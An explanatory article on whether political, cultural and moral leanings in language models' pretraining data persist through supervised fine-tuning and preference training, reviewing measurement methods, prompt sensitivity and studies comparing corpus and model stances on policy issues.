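# Do the political, cultural and moral leanings of pretraining data survive alignment training?

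## What does it mean for a leaning to survive alignment training?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the public web. People who write about immigration, taxes, religion or what children owe their parents usually have an opinion, and some opinions appear far more often than others. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. This is called alignment training, or post-training. Researchers disagree about whether the political, cultural and moral leanings of the original text survive it, partly because "survive" can mean at least four things.

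### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts each token well from the ones before it. Nobody marks the text as right or wrong. Editorials for and against a wealth tax are both text to predict, so the model learns to write either. Which one it writes more readily depends on how often each kind appeared in the data and in what contexts.

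Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version writes George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Asked whether the minimum wage should rise, such a model may produce an op-ed, a forum argument or six more survey questions. Its opinion, to the extent it has one, is a tendency across many possible continuations.

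Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt in which one is rated better than the other. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The model in training then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty often discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Many developers now add more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, largely mathematics and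 code, where political opinion has little chance to appear.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that developers typically build the reward model from an existing language model. A leaning from pretraining could therefore reach the finished assistant through the model being trained, the reward model that scores its outputs, or both.

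The stages differ enormously in size. Most developers do not publish their data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these amounts for the version intended for ordinary chat:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs, code, mathematics, an encyclopedia | 5.9 trillion tokens |
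| Midtraining, a last phase of base-model training | A smaller, higher-quality selection with many mathematics, code and question-answering tasks | 100 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 260,000 prompts |

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes of pretraining text, 3 gigabytes of SFT data and 810 megabytes of preference data. The pretraining text is thus about 1,350 times as large as the SFT data and 5,000 times as large as the preference data. The difference in time was smaller. The Olmo team spent roughly 56 days on its larger reasoning model, 47 of them on the base model and nine on post-training.

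Proportions like these are one reason to expect leanings to last. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues examine the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). According to this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If a view on abortion resembles a piece of knowledge, a few gigabytes of sample answers should not remove it.

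The inference is weaker than it looks, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a target score. On their reading, the hypothesis is that this program is short for many hard tasks. But "always favour the policy" is a short program too. If a little post-training can greatly change how a model performs on tasks, it can presumably greatly change the opinions it expresses as well. Post-training examples are also much closer than pretraining data to the situation in which somebody asks the model for its view, because they show the model answering a user.

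Developers also shape the data at both stages. For pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues kept only English web pages, sorted them into 24 topics (including politics) and set each topic's share by its effect on test scores, which greatly raised the share of science and software. In post-training, other companies' models wrote much of the data. The team replaced example answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. For many preference pairs, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the better answer and a tiny Qwen model wrote the worse one. These answers could pass on any leanings of the models that wrote them. The team also deliberately screened out one leaning by removing SFT examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", along with examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters.

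### Leanings and stances

A stance is the position a document or answer takes on one issue, which can be support, oppose or neutral. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of a prompt that calls for a stance. "What is the current immigration rate?" does not call for one, because a model can answer it correctly without taking a position on immigration.

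A leaning is a consistent tilt of a text collection or a model towards one side of a political, cultural or moral question. One answer is not enough to establish a leaning, because developers normally run their models with some randomness, and a model can support a position in one run and oppose it in the next. A small change in the question's wording can also reverse the answer. Ceron and colleagues therefore treat a model as holding a position only to the extent that it supports or opposes an issue consistently. They avoid the word "bias" because many readers take a bias to be something that needs correcting. "Leaning" is likewise meant only as a description. A model with no leaning on a question is evenly split on it, which does not always make it fair or right.

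Bhatia and colleagues add a distinction between a model's values, which are latent, and its stances, which are visible in its answers. They estimate the model's value on a topic by averaging its stances over many answers, which gives the shares of support, neutrality and opposition. The distinction becomes important once a model has learned to avoid taking sides.

### Four meanings of "survive"

When somebody claims that a leaning survived post-training, the claim could be any of these:

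- The direction of the lean is the same. A model that favoured a policy before still favours it.
- The strength of the lean is the same. The model favours the policy by about as much as it did.
- A difference between two base models remains after developers have tuned both.
- The lean is still inside the model, but the model no longer voices it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Two base models, A and B, answer the same set of questions about one policy. 70% of A's answers support the policy and 30% oppose it, so A leans towards it. B's answers are split evenly, so B has no leaning. Both models then go through the same post-training.

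Suppose that both tuned models support the policy in 90% of their answers. A's lean has kept its direction and doubled, from 20 points above an even split to 40. Somebody who tested only A would probably conclude that post-training had amplified a leaning from pretraining. B makes that conclusion doubtful, because it started with no lean and also reached 90%. The two models no longer differ, so their answers no longer show any sign that the pretraining text affected the result.

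Suppose instead that A ends at 85% and B at 65%. Post-training has again moved both models towards the policy, this time by 15 points each, but the 20-point gap between them is intact. What the models learned in pretraining still shows, even though neither has kept its original figure. (How intact the gap is depends on the scale. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.12, because the step from 70% to 85% is larger on that scale than the step from 50% to 65%.)

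If both models end at 50%, post-training has neutralised A's lean. The lean's direction and strength are no longer visible, and neither is the difference between the models. B's figure has not changed, so a researcher who tested only B would conclude that post-training has no effect on this issue.

Survival is harder to judge when A learns to decline to take a side. Suppose the tuned model sets out considerations on both sides in 80 of every 100 answers and takes no position. Of the other 20 answers, 14 support the policy and 6 oppose it. Support has fallen from 70% of all answers to 14%, but among the answers that take a side, the split is still 70 to 30, as in the base model.

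Both descriptions are accurate, so two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A has moved a long way towards neutral when measured by the three shares that Bhatia and colleagues use, but a score that leaves out neutral answers shows no change.

The more useful description depends on how people use the model. A voter who asks it about the policy will usually get an answer that favors neither side. A company that trains away the model's reticence, or uses it to grade essays about the policy, where it cannot decline, may find the old leaning in its output again. But a 70/30 split in a fifth of the answers is weak evidence of a hidden leaning. The questions on which the model still takes a side may be unusual, and a researcher would need a test that doesn't depend on the model volunteering a view.

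### Neutralised, left in place or pushed

Post-training can affect a leaning in three ways. It can neutralise the lean, so that the tuned model favours neither side. It can leave the lean in place, with roughly the same direction and strength. Or it can push the model, by creating a new lean or by strengthening or reversing an existing one. These outcomes can also occur together. When A and B end at 85% and 65%, post-training has pushed both models and left the difference between them in place. A single assistant could also be neutral on abortion, unchanged on the duties of children and newly favourable towards its developer's home country.

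A push may be deliberate, since a developer may well want favourable answers about its own government or products, but it can equally come unintentionally from the tastes of the people who rated the answers or from the model that wrote the examples. These sources are hard to tell apart from the outside.

Whether it is worth balancing the political leanings in pretraining data depends on what post-training does to them. If post-training reliably neutralises them, a team that spends months balancing its web pages has mostly wasted its time. If post-training leaves them in place, choosing web pages is among the most political decisions the team makes. And if post-training pushes the model towards a leaning of its own, it makes more sense to inspect the answers and ratings used in post-training, which at a few gigabytes are a manageable amount.

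Companies, universities and governments that do their own post-training on open base models need to know what leanings they have inherited. If every model ended at 90% regardless of where it started, they could choose a base model on price and ability alone. If the gap between A and B persists, they also have to consider the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues argue that choosing a base model is as much a choice of values as of performance.

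Auditors probably have the hardest job, since they usually see only part of the process. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of these, the developer had published the weights but given only limited access to the data and code, and none of the 27 broke down its pretraining text by domain fully enough to meet the audit's criterion. An auditor can run such a base model but cannot compare its answers with the text it was trained on. For most commercial assistants, the auditor has no base model to run and can measure only the finished product. A result of 90% support from that product is compatible with a base model at 70%, 50% or 20%.

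## How can political and moral leanings be measured before and after post-training?

Most tests of a model's opinions are adapted from tests for people. Researchers give the model a statement from a survey or a voting-advice website and record whether its answer agrees. This works fairly well for an assistant, but a base model only continues text, so a careless comparison of the two mostly measures how well each model answers in the required format.

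Researchers use three types of test: questionnaires with fixed answers, free-text answers that a second model classifies, and the probability that a model assigns to partisan writing. This problem affects each type very differently.

### Fixed answers read from token probabilities

In the most common test, the researcher writes a statement, lists the permitted answers from "A. Agree strongly" to "E. Disagree strongly" and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the researcher looks only at those for the permitted answers. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, take the most probable letter as the model's answer. The procedure involves no randomness and can be used on both base and tuned models.

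The probabilities also show how strong a preference is. The usual measure is the log-odds of "agree" against "disagree". Zero means no preference, a positive value means a preference for "agree", and a negative value means a preference for "disagree".

Suppose a base model puts 0.4% of its probability on "agree" and 0.2% on "disagree". The log-odds of agreeing are ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. A tuned model with 66% on "agree" and 33% on "disagree" has the same log-odds, so this measure shows no change.

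But the base model's figure is based on much less evidence. Compliance, the share of a model's probability that falls on the permitted answers, is 99% for the tuned model and 0.6% for the base model. The base model's other 99.4% is on tokens the test doesn't count, such as a line break before the next question. Some of those tokens may begin a differently worded answer, such as "No" or "Absolutely not", that points the opposite way. The base model's score is also fragile, because moving another 0.3% of the total probability to "disagree" would lower the log-odds to -0.22 and make the model appear to oppose the statement.

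Models often fail to answer in the requested format. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and OLMo models for a "yes" or "no" and searched the ten most likely next tokens for either word. In the base models, neither word was usually among them, so the team could not calculate a score.

Even with high compliance, this kind of test shows only which answer the model would start with. It doesn't show what the model would write in an open-ended response, including any refusal to take sides.

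### Why a score near zero may not mean neutrality

Some models agree with a statement and also with its reversal. Take "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "The government should not raise the minimum wage". A careful test asks both and counts disagreement with the second as support for the policy. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Agrees with the statement | Agrees with the reversal | Average support for the policy |
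|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agrees with nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Supports the policy | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The first three models all score 50%, although only the first is evenly split on each statement. The averaging keeps a habit of saying yes or no from counting as a political view. But a reader who sees only the score cannot tell a balanced model from one whose answers have nothing to do with the minimum wage.

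Without reversed statements, the same habits can look like a political leaning. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and simulated a model that agrees with all of them. It matched left-wing and centrist parties better than right-wing ones because right-wing parties disagreed with more of the statements. A base model with a habit of agreeing would therefore look left-wing on these statements. If post-training removed the habit, the model would appear to have moved to the right.

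Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, make a similar point about the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from -10 to 10. Random guessing, or always picking the first option, averages out to the exact centre if the researcher varies the order of the options, while always agreeing can push a model towards an edge. A single run is less reliable than an average. Their reconstruction of the scoring implies that random answers have a standard deviation of about two points on the economic axis, so a base model could easily land two points left of centre by chance.

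### Can questionnaires assess base models at all?

Haller and colleagues provide the clearest case of a fixed habit. To get usable answers from base models, they showed each model 60 political questions with a Swiss member of parliament's yes-or-no answers, then asked a new question about values. They repeated this with the answers of many other members.

The base version of OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "no" in all 1,222 cases. These cases covered only seven target questions, and the pattern did not hold with shorter prompts. The model answered "no" to statements about the free market and about redistribution alike, so its answers are not good grounds for placing it on the left or the right. The tuned version answered "yes" 66 times and "no" 1,156 times, which suggests that the habit of answering "no" largely survived tuning, whether or not the model's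 political leanings changed.

Labat and colleagues tested the problem on a larger scale, with more than thirty models and questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of public attitudes. They asked each question in eight languages, with all 120 orderings of its five possible answers, two kinds of answer label and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 5,760 versions per question. They measured how often a model gave its most frequent answer. Someone with a firm view would score near 100%, and random choice gives 20%.

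Only seven models, all of them tuned, reached 40% on the first ten questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 27.6%, compared with 62.7% for the tuned version. The base models' answers depended heavily on the order of the options. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, conclude from these results that surveys could not assess the bias of base models. (Yvon worked on both studies.) Ceron and colleagues had the same problem two years earlier. They tried base models but left them out because the answers were unreliable, so they could not say whether RLHF had affected the opinions they found.

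The conclusion is fair for a survey that asks each question once, but probably too strong as a general rule. A model that always picks the first option would score 20% across all 120 orderings, so the extra 7.6 points for the Llama base model may reflect a weak preference for particular answers. Labat and colleagues also pooled the languages, so a model that reliably gives one answer in Czech and another in French counts as inconsistent.

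The rise from 27.6% to 62.7% could mean that post-training gave Llama firmer views, or only that it taught the model how multiple-choice questions work. The pattern across questions suggests some of both. The tuned model answered very consistently on paying to prevent pollution, but its answers on whether work should always come before leisure split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and neither. Learning the format alone should have made its answers to both questions more consistent.

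### Free-text answers sorted by a second model

In the second family of tests, the researcher asks the model to write an opinion or an essay, then has another model label each answer as supporting, opposing or neither. Bhatia and colleagues summarize such labels as shares of support, neutrality and opposition.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They used ten prompts, such as a request to write a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition, and GPT-4 labelled each response's stance. In a sample of 200, its labels matched human ones for 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. This agreement is impressive, but less so than it sounds, because 79% of the sample disagreed with the proposition, so always choosing "disagree" would have been right 79%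 of the time.

The written answers often contradicted the multiple-choice ones. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote a text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement.

Free text can also show that a model avoids taking sides, which a forced choice hides. When Röttger and colleagues offered the test's four options without insisting on one, several GPT models gave no valid answers. The team read 100 invalid answers from ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had pressed models to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried this too, even warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die, but both versions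 of GPT-4 still almost never chose an option.

Free text is a better test of assistants than questionnaires, because people ask assistants to write things but rarely to answer questionnaires. It works poorly for base models, because the classifier has to give one label to whatever continuation they produce, and "neither" would cover both a balanced essay and a page of irrelevant text. The classifier can also have its own leaning, which can be detected by comparing its labels with human labels only if the humans don't share that leaning.

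### The probability of partisan text

The third family of methods tests the model on existing political texts, without asking it anything. The researcher runs the texts through the model and records the probability it assigns to each token given the ones before. If the model predicts one party's writing better than another's, researchers interpret this as a difference in how well it has learned the two parties' language. Lerner and Yvon did this with manifestos and parliamentary speeches, using perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) and related scores.

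A test based on predicting text suits base models well because that is what they do. The model doesn't have to choose from a list of answers, and the researcher can give a tuned model exactly the same text.

Longer texts give the model more context, which makes later words easier to predict. Text lengths differed a lot between parties, so Lerner and Yvon selected texts of matching length. Models also split text into tokens differently, so scores per token are not comparable across model families. The tuned models in Lerner and Yvon's study assigned lower probabilities to political texts from all parties than the untuned models did, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the gaps between parties.

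A more basic limitation is that a model can predict a view without holding it. A newspaper that quotes a nationalist party in order to attack it still trains the model to predict nationalist speeches, and a party that writes in clichés will be easy to predict whatever it stands for. The test also captures little of how post-training changes a model's answers. Developers could train a model to support a wealth tax in every conversation, and the probability it assigns to old speeches against the tax might hardly change. A stable result on this test is decent evidence that what the model learned about political language has survived, but weak evidence about the advice it would give a voter.

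### How much does the wording matter?

Slightly rewording a question can shift a result by as much as the effect being studied. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral how it "perceives" each proposition instead of asking for its "perspective" on it, the economic score went from -3.6 to -6.0 and the social score from -5.2 to -3.5. Across all ten wordings, each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its strength.

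Surveys of cultural values have the same weakness. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international surveys to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the results by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Someone who changed the format between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the format for a difference between cultures. Adding a neutral option can matter even more. GPT-4o's apparent preference for some countries' lives over others disappeared once "no preference" was available.

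Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), however, tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open formats. The findings conflict partly because of the choice of questions. Röttger and colleagues found contradictions concentrated in a subset of propositions, and Labat and colleagues found near-total consistency on some questions and almost none on others. Average consistency over thousands of questions can therefore be high even when answers to the contested ones are unstable.

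The remedy is to vary every part of the prompt that should not affect the measured leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) calls a single prompt wording insufficient for studying political bias. Ceron and colleagues used three paraphrases of each statement, a version with "not" added, an opposite without "not", and both orders of the answer labels. They also drew 30 answers to each prompt and required a clear majority, with a 95% confidence interval entirely outside the range from 45% to 55%.

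Reversed statements were the hardest test. On a scale from -1 (fully reversed answers) to 1 (identical answers), Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 on paraphrases, about the same as human volunteers (0.90). When "not" was added to the statement, the humans scored -0.69 and the model only -0.36. Testing with paraphrases alone would have made the model look reliable.

Repeated sampling shows whether a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and rewording shows whether they vary when the prompt changes. Imagine one model that agrees half the time under every wording, and another that always agrees under half the wordings and always disagrees under the rest. Both agree in 50% of their answers, but sampling one prompt a thousand times would make the second model look completely certain. Debevc and colleagues, who ran 300 prompt configurations per model, distinguish such cases by splitting the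 total variance in a score into variance within prompts and variance between prompts. In this example, the first model's variance is all within prompts and the second's is all between them.

### What a fair before-and-after comparison needs

Researchers need to ask the base and tuned versions of a model the same questions in the same format, and the base version needs help to produce an answer. The best help so far is the worked examples that Haller and colleagues put in the prompt. These concentrate the probability on "yes" and "no", so the two versions can be compared. With this method, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated by 21 points how much Swiss politicians agreed that a parent should stay at home, and the tuned version underestimated it by 26.5 points.

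However, the last example in the prompt strongly influenced the answer, and replacing the politicians' answers with random ones sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. The method therefore measures how a model continues someone else's questionnaire answers, and a tuned model may respond differently when a user asks it directly.

Researchers should report compliance, the share of responses that give one of the allowed answers, with every score from a fixed-answer test. If compliance is still under 1% after worked examples, they should report that the test failed, since a score of zero would suggest that the model is neutral. The test should include equal numbers of statements and their reversals, with separate results for each, to show whether the model tends to agree with both. Neutral answers and refusals should also be counted separately.

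The study then has to show that the change is larger than the noise from wording. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, scores varied by about 16 points across paraphrases even with worked examples, so a 15-point shift measured with one wording would be very weak evidence of a real change. Averaging over 50 wordings would reduce the uncertainty to roughly 16/√50, or 2.3 points, and make the same shift convincing, provided that the errors are independent across wordings. More paraphrases will not correct for a model that answers yes to everything, so the reversals are also necessary.

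No single family of test covers both the base model and the post-trained assistant. Tests that use worked examples or partisan text can show the base model's leanings, and free text shows what users of the assistant will read. To find out whether differences between base models persist, a researcher also needs to give at least two of them the same post-training and the same test.

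## How slanted is the training text, and do models' stances match it?

A leaning can survive from pretraining only if it was in the pretraining text. To check whether it was, Ceron and colleagues chose three open models whose pretraining datasets do not overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia 12B from the non-profit EleutherAI. Only Olmo 3 comes with its post-training data and a saved copy of the model from each stage, so their findings about post-training all come from one model family.

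### How many documents take a side?

The team drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used all of the DPO data because it has only about 255,000 documents. They excluded non-English text and each dataset's code and mathematics sections, so the percentages below are shares of ordinary English prose. The political share of all the training data is lower.

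Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions described the two sides in American terms, with "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. "Neutral" covers both centrist politics and text with no politics.

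| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

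On average, about 5.4% of pretraining documents take a political side, compared with 2.5% of post-training documents. However, the political content in the post-training data is much more one-sided.

Some of that may come from an assistant's politeness more than from partisan argument. One common topic among the political documents in the SFT data has keywords including "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "request". A refusal to write an insulting joke about an ethnic group would fit those keywords and could easily be labelled left, since the labelling instructions listed social justice as a progressive position.

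These ratios may be off because the two models mislabel some documents. On 2,923 American news articles with expert labels, they found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If this were the only error, the real ratios would be higher than the table shows. But the models also gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral articles, and this kind of error matters far more in a corpus where about 94% of the documents are neutral. If the models mislabelled just 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, nearly a third of the documents they called political would be neutral. In a second test, on 145 web documents, the models found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones, but the test included no neutral documents, so it could not measure how often the models mislabel them.

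The direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size. In the news test, wrong "left" labels were only slightly more common than wrong "right" labels, so such errors alone would be unlikely to create a left-leaning majority.

Ceron and colleagues also tried to confirm the imbalance by matching web addresses to 94 American news outlets. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) count as left-leaning on their list, so picking outlets at random would give nearly the same result.

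The mix of training text is also changing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that the data may tilt towards low-quality or polarised content because some sites block AI companies' crawlers. Propaganda is growing too in Common Crawl, the public web archive that most open corpora draw on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted roughly 40,000 English-language items there from a Russian propaganda network, up from 37 a year earlier.

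### From two sides to eight policy issues

The left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differed in topic, which a single ratio doesn't show. The left-leaning ones dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws, Christianity and net neutrality. Ceron and colleagues therefore compared data and models on eight policy issues. Support for an expanded welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy or a liberal society counts as left, and support for free-market economics, law and order, budget restraint or limits on migration counts as right.

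GPT-5.4 mini labelled each document's stance on each issue as support, oppose or neutral. A dataset's stance score on an issue is then

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

With three documents in favour and one against, the score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. For law and order, 705 were in favour and 919 against, for a score of −0.13, which is close to an even split. The score excludes neutral documents and does not depend on the total number, so 3,000 documents in favour and 1,000 against would also score 0.5.

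The labels are more reliable for some issues than for others. When two people labelled 200 documents by hand, their agreement was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on budget restraint, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

To measure the models' stances, the team reused the 239 voting-advice statements from their earlier study, each in 72 wordings (six versions of the statement in 12 prompts). Each model answered every wording 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million in total. Agreeing that childcare should be free three days a week, for example, counts as support for the welfare state. A model's score on an issue is the average over all the statements on that issue and lies between −1 and 1. The team could then compare it with the score for the model's training data.

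### How well do the models match their data?

Every version of Olmo 3, from the base model to the finished assistant, leans toward the four left-coded policies and against free-market economics, budget restraint and limits on migration. Their stance on law and order, the remaining issue, is very weak. The base models' answers are less decisive. Olmo 3's base model has no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia has none on four.

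The datasets also lean in the same direction. The SFT data has a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five issues, and the DPO data does on three.

Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's eight scores and those of the data from the same stage:

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
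| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The result for Pythia is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. For Olmo 3, the correlation is already above 0.9 in the base model and rises only a little with further training. The researchers read this as a sign that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. They also point out that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

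### What can eight issues show?

A correlation over eight issues is a blunt instrument. It rises when the issues that the data favours most are also the ones the model favours most, but it takes no account of how strong the model's stances are. If post-training doubled every one of Olmo 3's scores, the correlation with any given dataset would stay exactly the same. The small rise from 0.92 to 0.96 is therefore no evidence that post-training left the strength of the lean alone. (The intervals overlap so much that the rise may not be real either.)

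A bigger problem is that four of the issues are left-coded and four are right-coded, so any left-leaning model will correlate strongly with any left-leaning corpus. Based on the published counts for RefinedWeb, a hypothetical model that supported all four left-coded policies and opposed all four right-coded ones with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of 0.88.

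The high correlations show that the models and the corpora both lean left, but they show little about whether a model has picked up the particular pattern of its own training text. Testing that would mean checking whether a model matches its own corpus better than other corpora, and the corpora are too alike for such a test. The four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. Olmo 3's base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956. Together, these two figures mathematically imply that the base model correlates with RefinedWeb at somewhere between 0.76 and 0.99, although RefinedWeb was not among its training datasets.

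### Supreme Court cases

It would help to test more issues, especially ones on which the public splits less neatly. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each ruling. The researchers put the same questions to eight tuned models and collected 30 answers per case from each.

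They then searched five open corpora for documents about each case. For a case on lethal injection, they searched for "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties, and retrieved 206 documents from Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). They used the average rating as the corpus's level of support for each ruling, to compare with the models' answers.

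Two tuned versions of the first Olmo 7B correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but they are arguably better evidence, because they come from 32 cases instead of eight and are harder to explain by a general lean to the left. A model that took the left's side in every case should have matched the Democrats in the survey, but both Olmo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

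It is less clear that they matched Dolma because they had trained on it. GPT-4o, Gemma and two Llama models, whose exact training text is not public, also correlated significantly with Dolma, as well as with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. BLOOMZ and T0, two older models, did not significantly match the corpora closest to their own training text. The labelling could also have inflated the match, because Llama 3 70B, which did the rating, was one of the eight models under test. If its own stances influenced its ratings, the corpora would appear to share the stances of language models in general. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.68, so they could contain some of this bias.

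Xu and colleagues also compared the Olmo models with their post-training data and found no significant correlation. The test was very weak, so this result does little to show that the models' opinions came from pretraining. The SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so even one as strong as the best correlation with Dolma would have been borderline.

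### The C4 corpus

You, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Model in Bias*, examined 15 political topics in C4, a filtered web corpus used to train several Google models. Their project code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, uses ChatGPT and Claude to label documents while playing people with different politics. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives an example of the role changing the score, an editorial on tax reform that one persona rated −0.2 (slightly left) and two others rated 0.6 (clearly right).

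You et al. used equivalence tests, which suit the question well because they can provide positive evidence that a topic is balanced. An equivalence test checks whether the average falls inside a narrow band around zero. An ordinary significance test can detect a lean, but if it finds none, the sample may have been too small. The study found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, while economic topics were fairly balanced.

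This does not fit well with Ceron and colleagues' figures. In RefinedWeb, which also consists of filtered web pages, 397 documents supported free-market policies and 1,153 opposed them, a score of −0.49. The two teams probably selected different kinds of document. Ceron and colleagues first discarded everything without an evident partisan slant, while You and colleagues sampled documents by topic. A business article that takes the benefits of competition for granted would probably count in You and colleagues' study but not in Ceron and colleagues'. If so, whether the web leans left on economics depends on whether such articles count as political.

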